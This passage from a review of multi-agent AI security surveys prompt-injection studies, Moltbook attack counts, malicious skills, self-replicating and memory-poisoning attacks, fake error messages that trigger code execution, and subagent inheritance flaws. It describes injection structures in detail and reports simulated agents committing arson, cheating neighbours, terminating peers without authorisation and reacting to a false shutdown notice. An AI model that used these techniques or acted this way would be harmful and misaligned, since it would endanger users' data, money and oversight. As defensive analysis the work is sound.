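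Sometimes one tool meets all three conditions. Willison's example is a connector to GitHub, a code-sharing site, through which an agent could read problem reports that anyone can file, read its owner's private projects, and publicly propose changes. Vendors fixed most of the products in which researchers had found such vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave rather than by making the model harder to fool. A user who combines tools from several vendors can create the same vulnerability, which no single vendor can fix. Willison also distrusts filters advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks, because an attacker can keep rewording an attack until it gets through.

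Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this idea into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of the following properties within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy input;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- it can change the state of something or communicate externally.

If an agent needs all three, a person or another reliable check should approve what it does. The rule is broader than the trifecta because it also covers an agent's ability to "change the state". An injection that makes an agent delete a database or pay a false invoice does harm even if no data leaks.

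Meta applies the rule to an assistant that handles email. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders, work in a test environment with no real inbox, or read everything but need a person's approval to send anything new to strangers. Each choice makes the assistant less useful. An agent can also change configuration partway through a job, for example by browsing the web first, then permanently giving up its ability to communicate before it opens the private files.

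Meta wrote the rule for a single agent, which is a problem in a task system with several. In the insurer's pipeline, the intake agent reads strangers' documents, the assessor sees customers' policies and the payment agent sends money. Each could pass the test on its own, but together they have every property on the list, and text can travel from the intake agent to the payment agent. The operator therefore has to apply the rule to everything the agents pass between them. The one-session limit is also a problem, because persistent memory can bring in a stranger's text from an earlier session.

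Meta acknowledges that a system can satisfy the rule and still fail, for instance when a user clicks through a warning without reading it. The rule also does not stop lesser harms, such as a false statement in a summary.

### Entry into an open society

An OpenClaw agent on Moltbook often meets all three of Willison's conditions in ordinary use, because it has access to its owner's files and messages, reads strangers' posts, and can comment. The agent is there to read posts and comment on them, so under the Rule of Two the owner can only remove its access to private data. The owner would have to send a separate agent with nothing worth stealing, which would be safer but would know very little about its owner.

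A timer starts the agent's routine, which fetches the feed and fills the agent's context with posts by strangers. The attacker doesn't have to guess which document a particular worker will open, and can see from the replies which wording works. Usually no human reads the posts before the agent does.

The site's instruction files shape what agents do on these visits. *Form Without Function* (2026) compares 41 versions of the files with the agents' behaviour and concludes that agents carry out numbered steps but largely ignore general advice. The files encouraged agents to upvote helpful contributions, yet 97.3 per cent of comments received no upvotes. About 91 per cent of authors never returned to their own thread, and the routine had no step telling them to until 1 March. If that conclusion is right, an attacker would gain more from altering the routine than from writing a persuasive post.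 Only Moltbook's owner, or someone who broke into its servers, could alter it for every agent that fetches the file.

Posts that contain instructions are also normal on Moltbook. Manik and Wang (2026), in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*, scored 39,026 posts against a list of words and command-like expressions and found that 18.4 per cent contained language that could prompt a reader to act. Such a list cannot distinguish useful tips from malicious instructions. A filter that removed every post containing instructions would remove much of what agents exchange there.

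### Attacks counted on Moltbook

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, studied a public archive of Moltbook's first nine days, with 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments by 27,269 agents. A pattern-matching program flagged 15,915 of these items as attacks, a little over 3 per cent. It classed 61.5 per cent of the attacks as API injection, 31.9 per cent as social engineering and 3.7 per cent as prompt injection. Social engineering means manipulating the target by persuasion or deceit instead of exploiting a technical flaw. On Moltbook it often consisted of essays urging agents to free themselves from human control. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the most effective attacks on agents are social.

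The small share for prompt injection depends heavily on the detector. It amounts to about 590 items, but a second scan of the same material, in the paper's appendix, found 5,105 attempts to manipulate agents, including stock phrases of prompt injection. The paper's main example of prompt injection is a post that describes a flaw in the site's voting system and includes code to exploit it, which most security researchers would not call prompt injection. Its examples of the main attack types include none of API injection, the largest category. The categories also overlap. If an essay about liberation leads an agent to drop its owner's rules, the essay has worked as an instruction even though the agent read it as data. The comparison between 31.9 and 3.7 per cent is therefore mostly a comparison of writing styles.

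Zhang and colleagues also found that attack posts scored 309 on average, compared with 51 for other posts, and received about twice as many comments. They infer that the platform rewards attacks, but scripts probably produced much of the difference in scores. Four posts scored between 586,000 and 731,000 and account for more than half of all the points that attack posts received. The top score is about 27 times the number of agents in the dataset, and the post about the voting flaw had shown everyone how to cast many votes at once. The gap in comments is smaller and perhaps more believable.

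Agents' replies are better evidence of how they interpreted the attacks. Of these replies, 17.0 per cent discussed the attack as an interesting idea, 7.5 per cent gave a warning or reported it, and 4.9 per cent complied. The last figure is the study's closest to a success rate, but it covers only what agents wrote, and an agent may say it has carried out an instruction when it hasn't.

The study's other main finding is what Zhang and colleagues call the "illusion of sociality". Within days the agents were discussing governance and trade and had founded 50 communities about religion. Posts friendly to humans outnumbered hostile ones by 21 to 1. But the agents had very little conversation with each other. Of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted, only 4.1 per cent did so in both directions. Nearly 89 per cent of comments replied to the original post, no exchange went deeper than four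 levels, and about half of all comments were copies of other comments. The quarter of agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy interacted with 38 per cent fewer partners than the quarter just below them.

An attacker would struggle to win another agent's confidence over a long exchange on a site where hardly any agents answer back. Broadcasting hostile instructions to many agents is easier. Among posts that received any comments, the median time to the first was 16 seconds, well before a moderator could have looked at the post.

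The results also add to doubts about how many of Moltbook's accounts are independent. Ten accounts wrote about 48 per cent of all comments, and three of those ten also wrote top-scoring attack posts. About 13.7 per cent of agents showed signs of a shared owner, such as numbered names or identical posts. Activity peaked during American and European working hours. Zhang and colleagues take this as indirect evidence that people were running most agents by hand, but automated agents would produce the same pattern if they ran on laptops that sleep at night.

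The security firm 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, covered a longer period with a different method. It used a language model to sort 228,684 posts from seventeen days by type of harm, and a cybersecurity expert reviewed the posts that the model had marked as malicious. The model judged 18.28 per cent of all posts harmful. Most of these were manipulative in tone, a category that 10a Labs admits may be too broad. Explicitly malicious posts numbered 3,378, or 1.48 per cent of the total. 10a Labs grouped these by meaning into 74 classes, including trading scams, attempts to obtain passwords and access keys, and instructions to run commands on the agent's own machine. Many of the malicious posts appeared in ordinary discussions about tools and trading, where an agent looking for help would come across them.

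Two accounts wrote everything in the largest of the 74 classes, a trading scam, and two wrote everything in the next largest, so the number of classes is not a count of attacker groups. Another pair of accounts, probably under one person's control, published 7,179 posts on 31 January, 4,999 of them in a single minute. If 10a Labs counted all of these as harmful, that pair produced about a sixth of the harmful posts in the study. Moltbook added its puzzle for new posts shortly afterwards, but 10a Labs notes that a person or a language model can solve it.

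Of those 7,179 posts, 1,884 contained a prompt injection disguised as a system message, meant to make readers upvote posts and follow accounts. That is more than three times as many as Zhang and colleagues found on the whole site in nine days. *Lessons from Moltbook* (Tran, 2026) cites an assessment that found 506 injections in the first 72 hours, and research that attributed most of the injection activity to one actor. The counts differ because the detectors differ, and a single script can change any of these counts within a minute.

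None of these figures measures how many agents an attack took over. 10a Labs says that it documents exposure and did not try to measure compromise. One anonymous agent on Moltbook came closer with a crude test. It published a post containing a hidden instruction that asked agents to reply with a code word. Zhang and colleagues describe the post but don't report how many agents replied. Even a full count would show only how many agents obeyed a harmless request, and an agent that repeats a code word may still refuse to send its owner's passwords.

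### Skills and packages as a second way in

An attacker can also reach an agent through software that its owner installs, such as an OpenClaw skill. Jin and colleagues treat the developer of a malicious skill as a separate kind of adversary, who does not need to control what the agent reads but does need someone to install or activate the skill. After that, the attacker is in a much stronger position than someone who writes a forum post, because the agent consults the skill as one of its own tools across sessions, and any code in the skill can do harm without influencing the model.

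According to Tran, researchers found malware in hundreds of skills in the OpenClaw marketplace, some of which copied the keys to cryptocurrency wallets or collected passwords saved in the browser. Agents on Moltbook also discussed whether to trust other people's code, which was the third most common topic among posts with more than 50 comments.

A forum post can also carry hostile instructions, and the injection only has to work once. 10a Labs found a post that announced a new skill and gave a command to download it from a stranger's server into an agent's skills folder. Another post, presented as a three-minute guide to joining a community, led to software that enrolled the machine in a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and stole its access keys. A third offered free use of an expensive model through a stranger's server. An agent that accepted would have sent every later prompt through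 that server, whose owner could read the prompts and alter the answers.

Task systems also rely on outside packages, including code libraries and connectors of the kind Willison describes. A company can approve a short list of packages, check each version before using it and stop its agents from adding to the list. With OpenClaw, each owner makes those decisions, and an agent with permission to run commands may be able to install a skill when its owner isn't watching.

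## How instructions spread from agent to agent and persist in memory

An attacker who hijacks one agent gets only that agent's access. In the coding team, the worker that reads a hostile bug report may not have access to customer data, but the database worker does. The attacker can gain more access if the first agent repeats the hostile text to other agents, or if an agent saves the text and reads it again during more sensitive work.

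By early 2024, researchers were building attacks that spread from agent to agent. That March, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi described Morris II, an attack named after a 1988 internet worm, which spread between email assistants. According to the survey of earlier attacks in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), these assistants automatically indexed incoming mail and retrieved parts of it when writing new messages, so text from a hostile email could end up in a message the assistant wrote. Agent Smith, by Gu and colleagues, used a manipulated image instead of text. The paper's title claims that one image can jailbreak a million agents "exponentially fast".

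### Prompt Infection in a task system

In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) asked whether hostile text could spread beyond the agent that reads it and take over agents that never see outside content. One part of their injection overrides the agent's instructions, and another assigns tasks to agents according to their roles and tools. A third part is a data field that travels with the text, where agents record information. The fourth tells each agent to copy the whole injection into its output.

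With the notebook, agents can together steal data that none of them could steal alone. A web-reading agent picks up the text from a page and passes it on. The database agent adds private records to the notebook, and a coding agent writes a program that sends the notebook to the attacker's server. Spreading scams, malware links or false content takes less cooperation. The agents pass the text along until the last one gives the user the attacker's message, without the copying instructions, so that the user sees nothing odd.

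Lee and Tiwari tested the attack on simulated applications in which the first agent read emails, PDFs or web pages, and others, such as a strategist, a summariser and an editor, refined its output. All the agents ran on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI models that are now several generations old. In some runs every agent saw the full message history, and in others agents saw only part of it. For comparison, Lee and Tiwari also tested a simpler injection that told the first agent to output a command, which the second agent might then obey, but included no instruction to copy itself further.

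With full histories, the self-replicating attack did better than the simpler attack on scams, malware and false content, by 13.92 per cent with GPT-4o and 209 per cent with GPT-3.5. For data theft, self-replication helped with three agents, but with more agents the simpler attack did better by an average of 8.48 per cent. Lee and Tiwari suggest that having to copy the injection at every step made an already complicated theft harder.

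With partial histories, the self-replicating attack succeeded about 20 per cent less often, and the simpler one rarely got beyond two agents. An illustrative calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why partial histories matter. Suppose each handoff independently passes the injection on with probability p. The injection then survives n handoffs with probability pⁿ. If p is 0.8, it survives five handoffs with probability 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. For it to survive five handoffs 80 per cent of the time, each handoff would have to pass it on about 96 per cent of the time.

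When every agent can read the full history, one agent that ignores the injection does not stop it from spreading, because the next agent can still read it. Assuming that the handoffs are independent also favours the defender. An injection with an independent 80 per cent chance of passing each handoff has a 33 per cent chance of getting through five, but the chance is 80 per cent if four in five injections work on every agent built on a certain model and the rest work on none. A pipeline built entirely on one model may be closer to the second case.

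### Why the stronger model spread the attack better

The attacks succeeded more often against GPT-4o than against the weaker GPT-3.5. Of the self-replicating attacks that failed against GPT-4o, 66 per cent failed because the model ignored them. For GPT-3.5 this share was 9 per cent, and its other failures included taking no action, producing an error and copying the injection incompletely. The 66 per cent figure comes from Lee and Tiwari's breakdown of reasons for failure, so it is a share of failed attacks, although they write as if it were a share of all attacks.

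GPT-4o was therefore better at ignoring hostile text, but when it didn't ignore the text, it carried it out more reliably. A self-replicating injection depends on each agent copying it accurately and performing its assigned part, and GPT-4o made fewer mistakes at both. GPT-3.5's mistakes partly protected it. In the chain, a more capable model can lower p by ignoring more attacks and raise p by copying the rest accurately. Developers have since trained models against injections, so new experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger in current models.

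### Spread through a simulated town

Lee and Tiwari also simulated a closed town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents that had no shared job and met in random pairs to talk. Before each run, they compromised one agent by overwriting its system instructions. The experiment therefore shows how an injection might spread from a compromised agent, but doesn't test how hard it is to compromise the first one.

The number of infected agents followed a logistic curve. It grew almost exponentially at first, then slowed as infected agents increasingly met others that were already infected. The town of ten agents was fully infected after 4.7 turns on average, and the town of twenty after 6.3.

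A simple model, again an illustration and not from the paper, reproduces this shape. Suppose that N agents pair off at random each turn and I of them are infected. An infected agent's partner is uninfected with probability (N−I)/(N−1), so the expected number of mixed pairs is I(N−I)/(N−1). If the injection passes on in a share b of those pairs, the expected number of new infections is

b · I(N−I)/(N−1).

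With b = 1 and ten agents, the expected number infected goes from 1 to 2, then 3.8, 6.4, 9.0 and almost 10. The table compares the experiment with the model. In the model, a town counts as fully infected when the expected number of uninfected agents falls below one half. For the three larger towns, the paper gives the time as a percentage of the number of agents, and the table converts these percentages into turns.

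| Agents in the town | Turns to full infection in the experiment | Turns in the model with b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.7 | 5 |
| 20 | 6.3 | 6 |
| 30 | about 7.0 | 7 |
| 40 | about 9.7 | 8 |
| 50 | about 10.7 | 8 |

The model fits well up to thirty agents. Infections can at most double each turn, so ten agents need at least four turns, and the town of ten came close to that limit. Nearly every conversation there between an infected and an uninfected agent must have passed the injection on. In the two largest towns, the injection spread more slowly than the model predicts. No single value of b fits every town. Setting b to 0.8 gives a closer prediction of ten turns for fifty agents, but it also gives six turns for ten agents, which is too slow.

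The infection took more than twice as long to spread through the largest town as through the smallest. Lee and Tiwari conclude that it spreads more efficiently in larger populations because the time per agent falls. But in any process that begins by doubling, the number of turns grows more slowly than the population, so the time per agent falls even if the spread is no more efficient.

### When an infection dies out

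Injections can also die out. Each agent in the town kept a memory of past events, and software retrieved three items at a time based on relevance, recency and importance. A language model scored importance from 1 to 10. It gave the bare injection an average of only 1.94, and the injection died out after about three turns because the software retrieved more important memories instead.

Lee and Tiwari then added an instruction for any model that rates memories to give this one a 10. GPT-4o did so in all 100 runs, and GPT-3.5 gave it an average of 9.84. The system retrieves high-scoring memories more often, and each retrieval makes a memory count as recent, so it is more likely to be retrieved again. The full spread in the table depends on this instruction.

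To include forgetting in the model, suppose that a share r of infected agents loses the injection each turn and can catch it again. The expected change per turn becomes

b · I(N−I)/(N−1) − r · I.

With a single infected agent, the fraction (N−I)/(N−1) equals 1, so the change is b − r. The fraction shrinks as more agents become infected, so an outbreak tends to die out if b is less than r, however large the town. If b is greater than r, the outbreak tends to grow until about N − (N−1)r/b agents are infected, which is about 38 for fifty agents with b = 0.8 and r = 0.2. Chance can still end an outbreak early, while only one or two agents are infected.

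The condition means that a defender can stop an outbreak without blocking every transmission. In the example, blocking more than three quarters of transmissions would bring b below 0.2 and make the outbreak shrink. Each agent that catches the injection could still do harm before losing it, so the files that the attacker wanted may leak before the outbreak dies out.

The condition also suggests that forgetting alone did not end the town's unaided outbreak. If agents lost the injection after three turns, r was about one third. The outbreak would still have grown if they had passed the injection on in nearly every conversation before then. The low importance score probably reduced b as well, because an agent can repeat only what its memory system retrieves.

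### Where real networks differ

In most networks, agents don't pair at random. The coding team's workers deal mostly with the coordinator, and a post on Moltbook reaches whoever happens to be looking, which may be a hundred readers or none. This uneven contact makes more outbreaks die at the start, but those that survive grow faster than expected from the average. Agents with different owners also run different models, check in at different times and have different memory settings, so b and r vary between agents.

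The model also assumes that each contact has the same chance of passing something on. This may be reasonable for an injection that works on a single reading, but it fits habits and shared beliefs less well. In *Indirect tipping*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) studied populations of agents that meet in random pairs and try to choose the same word. Once everyone had agreed on a word, committed agents tried to change it by always using another. For large populations running on one DeepSeek model, they calculated that 3 per cent of committed agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63 per cent.

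A committed group below such a threshold causes no lasting change, whereas in the simple model a single agent can start an outbreak. An attacker who wants to change what a population treats as normal may therefore need many accounts, which a Sybil attack can supply. Flint and colleagues also found that switching a group to an intermediate word first can take fewer committed agents in total than switching it directly, although this was true of fewer than one in ten such routes. They used small open-weight models, and their agents were choosing words rather than obeying hostile instructions.

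Agents also summarise and paraphrase the text they pass on, and an injection that loses its copying instruction spreads no further. In the chain formula, p would then fall from one handoff to the next, and the chance of the injection reaching the end of the chain would drop faster than pⁿ.

### Spread through shared files

A newer attack avoids this loss. *Share-Borne AI Virus* studies personal assistants that have private memories and never message each other. One assistant reads a poisoned report and saves its instructions in memory. When the user later asks for a handover note, the assistant includes the instructions in it. A colleague's assistant reads the note, and the cycle repeats. Reid and colleagues noticed this kind of unplanned connection through shared documents in companies.

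In the main version of the attack, an infected assistant also sends each new document to the attacker's outside service. The service inserts a clean copy of the injection and returns the document. The assistant has to retain in memory only the attacker's goal and a short instruction to use the service, so errors in the injection's wording do not build up as it spreads. In a version without the service, the text degraded along the way. Operators can block the stronger version by stopping assistants from sending files to unknown servers.

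The test worlds were simulations in which imaginary people asked their assistants to read, write and edit documents. An AI agent, with human supervision, tuned the attack on practice worlds. The researchers then froze the attack's wording and tested it in new worlds with new goals. In the larger worlds, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, with chains of up to eight hops. The share infected is partly a result of the researchers' design, because they had fixed in advance which assistant would read or write which document, and in what order.

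This result shows that self-replicating injections did not disappear with GPT-4o. It doesn't show whether models have become more resistant, because the attack, the connections and the memory all differ from Lee and Tiwari's. Other recent attempts have been less successful. According to *Share-Borne AI Virus*, Wu and colleagues poisoned the skill files of coding agents and then tried a version that spread through social posts, but that version never made a second hop.

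### How hostile text gets into memory

*Memory poisoning* means planting text in an agent's stored data to affect its later work. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), an automated system for testing OpenClaw-style agents, divides the attack into two phases. In the inject phase, hostile content from an email, web page or file gets the agent to alter a configuration file, add to its long-term memory or install a malicious skill. In the trigger phase, the stored text leads the agent to do something harmful. The attacker does not need to be present for the second phase, which may come days later in a conversation about something else.

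Where an agent saves injected text affects how often it reads that text again. In Lee and Tiwari's town, an agent recalled only three memories at a time, so an injection could be left out. An OpenClaw agent loads several files into its system prompt at the start of each session, including its behavioural instructions and main memory file. It therefore rereads a hostile sentence in one of those files every session, alongside its owner's instructions.

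Task systems can develop the same problem when they learn from past successes. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) considers a team of agents that saves complete records of solved tasks and uses them as experience for later ones. In its test, one hostile member solves the current task correctly but also copies a planted passage into its answer word for word. Because the team succeeds, it saves the record, including the passage. Saving only successful work therefore doesn't stop an attacker who solves the task correctly. As a team member, this attacker starts from a stronger position than a stranger who controls a web page.

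### False information from background tasks

An agent can acquire harmful memories without receiving any hostile instruction. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines the timer that wakes an OpenClaw agent to check mail, news or Moltbook while its owner is away. By default, these checks run in the same session as the owner's conversations, so what the agent reads during a check is still in its context when the owner next asks a question. If nothing seems to need attention, the owner sees no message.

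Suppose an email that appears to come from a colleague recommends a particular version of a program. The agent reads it while checking email in the background and saves the advice. Days later the owner asks for the program, and the agent installs that version. By then the memory may no longer record where the advice came from, so the owner may take it for the agent's own knowledge. If the agent had found the same claim while searching for the owner, it would probably have given a source the owner could check.

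Zhang and colleagues built an isolated copy of Moltbook to measure each step without exposing real agents. They planted false claims about software security, finance and academic references:

- In the same session, the claims misled agents in up to 61 per cent of cases.
- Routine saving moved false content into long-term memory at rates of up to 91 per cent.
- The influence on behaviour in later sessions reached 76 per cent.

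These are the highest rates, and they come from different tests, so multiplying them would not give the chance that a false post eventually changes an agent's advice. In a more realistic test, where the false posts were mixed with many harmless ones and the software trimmed old context, some false posts still influenced later sessions.

Apparent agreement among other users influenced agents most in the short term. An attacker can easily fake this agreement on a site where one person can run many accounts. A filter that looks for commands would miss the attack because the posts contain only false statements.

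The results apply to the OpenClaw version of 24 January 2026. A change proposed in February would delete the record of any background check that ended with nothing to report. According to Zhang and colleagues, the wider risk would remain, because background checks and conversations would still share a session.

### Eight simulated towns under attack

The New York company Emergence AI began a longer test of agents on 29 June 2026. It created eight simulated towns, each with ten agents, the same starting conditions and more than 120 tools. Seven towns each ran on a single model, and the eighth mixed several. Most towns ran for 16 days and the mixed one for 21, according to Inc. Russia. The town running on Grok 4.3 ended on its fourth day, after all ten agents ran out of the energy they needed to keep going, so only seven towns faced the attacks.

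Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban, mire azok felgyújtották a bankot* (2026) describes the first attack, a phishing campaign. An anonymous message linked to a page that offered free money and ready-made code. A second message, also with a link, appeared to come from a resident. The third contained the code itself, to reach agents that had not followed the links.

Agents in all seven towns recognised the threat and warned others, but some later used the material themselves. In the town running on Gemini 3.5 Flash, one agent ran code from the page that changed the town's database and increased the agent's balance. Three days later it burned down the bank because it believed this would create new money, roughly as the page had suggested. Another agent identified the attack within minutes but later copied the attacker's style to cheat its neighbours out of money. The scam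 was now spreading between residents without their needing to see the original message.

In the town running on Mistral Medium 3.5, three agents saved the attacker's code in their long-term notes as useful technical documentation. No town cleaned up after the attack. About 46 hours after the campaign ended, an agent in the Gemini town found the malicious link in an old message and tried to open it again. Nothing happened because the attacker's page was already offline. Techno-Science points out that someone checking right after the attack might have concluded that the problem was over. Because the link was in an old message, clearing only the agents' notes might not have prevented this attempt.

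A later attack planted a false notice that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down advanced AI systems, including the towns. Agents in every town reacted before checking it. In the DeepSeek town, an agent published a correction in the shared record after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but over the next five days residents made more than 500 queries that treated the shutdown as real. The agent that had published the correction made 56 of them. The correction did not remove the false notice from what the agents remembered or read.

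Emergence AI ran each version of the town only once, so the experiment shows that these things can happen but not how often. The towns also contained tools for theft and arson, which allowed some dramatic outcomes that an ordinary office assistant could not produce. The company concludes that the surrounding software should prevent agents from running or saving strangers' code, regardless of how the agents judge it. As Qubit notes, Emergence AI sells business services built on that principle, though it has also published the data.

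### Zenity's campaign on Moltbook

The best evidence outside simulations that one party can get many strangers' agents to act comes from the security firm Zenity. Zenity Labs' *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map* describes posts that its researchers wrote to get agents to open a link to Zenity's server. The researchers chose this action to be harmless, and the server recorded each visitor's internet address.

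Zenity first tested wording on its own agents, using copies of Moltbook's feed with one post replaced. Simple prompt injections mostly failed. Stories that ended with an open question worked better, as did posts about subjects already in an agent's instructions, such as its skills or its timed routine. On the live site, new posts stayed visible for only about five to ten minutes, and the site suspended accounts that posted repetitive text, so Zenity used several accounts, varied the text automatically and upvoted its own posts. One post received 35 upvotes, 14 of them from Zenity.

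In less than a week, the server logged more than 1,600 visits from over 1,000 addresses in more than 70 countries. Zenity counts each address as an agent, but several agents can share an address and one agent can use several over time. In its conclusions, Zenity puts the number of agents in the "hundreds". Even if that lower figure is right, a single party directed many agents with different owners through posts alone.

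Opening a link, though, is a minor action that owners often want their agents to take. Zenity, which sells protection against such attacks, argues that the same method could have been used for something much worse, but its campaign didn't test that. The campaign also didn't measure what the agents saved in memory.

The campaign also did not show an infection spreading in Lee and Tiwari's sense. Zenity's accounts published the posts, and each agent that read one could have responded to Zenity directly. If every visitor arrived that way, the total would grow with the number of posts and readers, rather than doubling as agents passed the instructions to one another. *Share-Borne AI Virus* makes the same distinction in its simulations. It counts an agent that reads the original poisoned file as exposed, and only an agent that catches the attack from another agent's file as infected.

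Zenity saw other agents republish variations of its posts, which suggests that some of the content spread further. But Zenity did not test an instruction to copy the posts, and accounts on Moltbook often repeat each other. Evidence of self-sustaining spread would have to include agents that followed the link after reading only another agent's version and then passed it on themselves. Zenity reports no count of such agents.

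## How agents identify each other and pass on authority

An agent on Moltbook has no good reason to trust a stranger's post, but most of the messages that agents act on come from senders they have some reason to trust, such as an owner, a coordinator or another worker. That trust can rest on provenance, as when a worker in a task system accepts the coordinator's requests because the same operator deployed them both. It can also rest on verification. In an open society, the agent or the software around it has to check evidence about the sender, such as a credential or a record of past behaviour. Otherwise, the agent has to do without trust.

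In many task systems no program makes this judgement, and the model usually treats a colleague's message as part of the job.

### How a relayed instruction gains authority

Suppose a fraudster writes directly to the payment agent in the insurer's pipeline from earlier and asks it to send a claim payment to a new bank account. The agent refuses because its instructions allow payment requests only from the assessor. The fraudster then puts the same request into a plumber's invoice, worded as a note that the plumber has changed banks.

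The intake agent reads the invoice and writes in its summary, "Update the payee's account before payment." The assessor finds that the policy covers the damage and the price is reasonable. It has no instructions about bank details, so it copies the new account from the summary into its approval. The payment agent sends the money because the request is properly worded and comes from the right agent.

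The payment agent is the confused deputy, because it used its authority to send money on behalf of someone who had none. Each message came from a genuine agent in the system. Requiring proof of the assessor's approval would not have stopped the payment, because the assessor did approve it. The mistake happened at the first handoff, when the intake agent turned a claim in an invoice into an instruction and omitted its source. The later agents could not recover the source from the message.

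Experiments suggest that models are more likely to comply with a request when it comes from another agent. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) cites work by Lupinacci and colleagues, who reported 100 per cent compliance with malicious requests from a peer agent, even among models that resisted the same injection when it reached them directly.

### False error reports

A hostile document can also influence which agent acts next. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) distinguishes the data that agents exchange from the metadata, such as status reports and error messages, that a coordinator uses to choose its next step. The paper's attack disguises hostile text as metadata.

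In the simplest example, a user asks a multi-agent system to show what is in a file, and the coordinator sends the job to a file-reading agent. The file contains a fake error message, which says that the reader lacks permission and must run the file as a Python program to get a key. The file-reading agent reports this error. Because the coordinator is designed to find another way when a step fails, it then asks a code-running agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote control of the user's machine.

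Triedman and colleagues tested the attack on AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, three open-source frameworks for building multi-agent systems, with near-default settings. The systems ran code from a malicious web page in 45 to 64 per cent of attempts, averaged across models, and in every attempt for some combinations of model and coordinator. Previously known prompt injections almost never made the systems run such code. Having agents act in a fixed order, with no coordinator choosing among them, did not prevent the attack.

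Refusals by individual agents did not always stop the attack. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a comment warning that it was a dangerous example nobody should execute, and the code-running agent executed it. In a Crew AI run, the coordinator reasoned that running the file might be unsafe and decided to "read the file safely". It created and read a dummy file, noticed that this wasn't what the user wanted, then returned to the original file and ran the attacker's program.

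These rates come from systems from early 2025 that included an agent able to run code, so they are a poor guide to how often the attack would work on a current product. Running code in an isolated container protects the rest of the machine, but the attacker can still access any passwords or emails inside the container.

Triedman and colleagues distinguish their attack from prompt injection, but it fits the broader definition because the agents follow text they were supposed to read as data. Disguising the attack as an error message still matters in practice, because a filter that looks for orders such as "ignore your instructions" may miss it, and an operator can't simply tell the coordinator to disregard errors.

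### What a subagent inherits

Some agents create others while they work. The new agent, a subagent, has the strongest possible provenance, since its own parent made it and gave it a job. Cai and colleagues assume that an attacker has already compromised one agent and examine what its subagents receive. They propose three rules for a sound system:

- A subagent should have only the memory that its parent selected for it.
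- It should be able to use only the tools that its role requires.
- Only its parent or the main agent should be able to terminate it.

They tested OpenClaw with mostly default settings and command-line access, and it enforced none of the three. In the memory test, they told the main agent to read out a file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn", then had it create a subagent to tell jokes about history. Nobody mentioned the file to the subagent, but it read the file out when the researchers used the word "popcorn". An injection in the main agent's context could reach a subagent in the same way.

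Another subagent could use far more tools than it needed. Following the researchers' instructions, it gave a disguised program permission to run, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. OpenClaw gave subagents every tool except those for managing sessions and let them fall back on the parent's login credentials, so a subagent meant for telling jokes could act with much of its parent's authority.

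The third rule failed in a test with two subagents that reported the price of Bitcoin. The researchers told one subagent, in ordinary language, to terminate the other. It found the other subagent and terminated it without asking the parent agent that had created them both. If the terminated subagent had been responsible for checking other agents' work, that checking would have stopped too.

Cai and colleagues describe another problem that limiting inheritance would not solve. A subagent starts with a copy of its parent's current context. If the operator later deletes an injection from the main agent's context, subagents that are already running still have it. The same applies if a user withdraws an instruction. In one test, the main agent checked that a file contained the word SAFE and recorded the result. A subagent then changed the file to COMPROMISED, but the record still listed it as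 safe.

Cai and colleagues issued most of the harmful instructions themselves, so their tests show what OpenClaw permits but not how often an outsider could get the same result. The attacks also worked with models from MiniMax, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI, which suggests that the cause is the software around the model. Two other frameworks, Agent Zero and Hermes, were less exposed. Their subagents start from a prompt written for their role instead of a copy of the parent's context, and Hermes asks the user to confirm some dangerous commands. The researchers attribute the lower exposure mainly to the two frameworks having fewer features, so a later version could introduce the same faults.

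Like the workers in Agent Zero and Hermes, those in the earlier coding team start with little beyond the coordinator's instructions. This limits what a compromised coordinator passes on by accident. But a worker still receives the hostile text if the coordinator includes it in those instructions.

### Instructions relayed across protocols

A company's agents increasingly communicate through published protocols. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, lets an agent use tools and data sources through programs called MCP servers. Google's Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent delegate work to another. When a system uses both, a request can start under one protocol and continue under the other.

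*Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, October 2026) reports that Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang each fixed a flaw in their MCP servers. Anas Mohiuddin Syed, an independent researcher, had reported it. The flaw, server-side request forgery, is an old one in web software. A tool accepts a web address from an agent and fetches whatever is there, without checking where the address leads. An attacker who steers the agent can supply the address of a machine inside the company's network. The server, an ordinary program, is then the confused deputy, because it can reach that machine and the attacker can't.

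Google's flaw was in a toolbox for connecting agents to databases. Its public advisory credits Syed and rates the flaw's severity 8.0 out of 10. Much of the account of the other fixes comes from Syed himself. He writes that JPMorgan had two tools for fetching documents. One checked addresses against an approved list, but the other fetched any address it received. JPMorgan had adapted the component from an Amazon project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller. Syed had predicted in May that teams with no code or owner in common would make this mistake. The five fixes support his prediction, but without a count of the servers that don't have the flaw, they are little evidence of how common it is.

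An attacker can exploit a request forgery flaw with only one agent they can steer and one vulnerable server, so instructions don't need to pass between agents. Fixing the server also doesn't change how readily agents follow the instructions they receive. Some news coverage nevertheless treats the fixes as evidence that hostile instructions spread from agent to agent. Developpez's *Le Model Context Protocol (MCP), utilisé pour les communications entre agents IA* reports that in each case an attacker could make one agent relay instructions to others.

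The claim about relaying belongs to a separate argument, which the preprint *Protocol Pivoting* (2026) named. Syed (2026), in *Security Considerations for Model Context Protocol (MCP) Implementations in AI Agent Systems*, sets out the attack in four steps:

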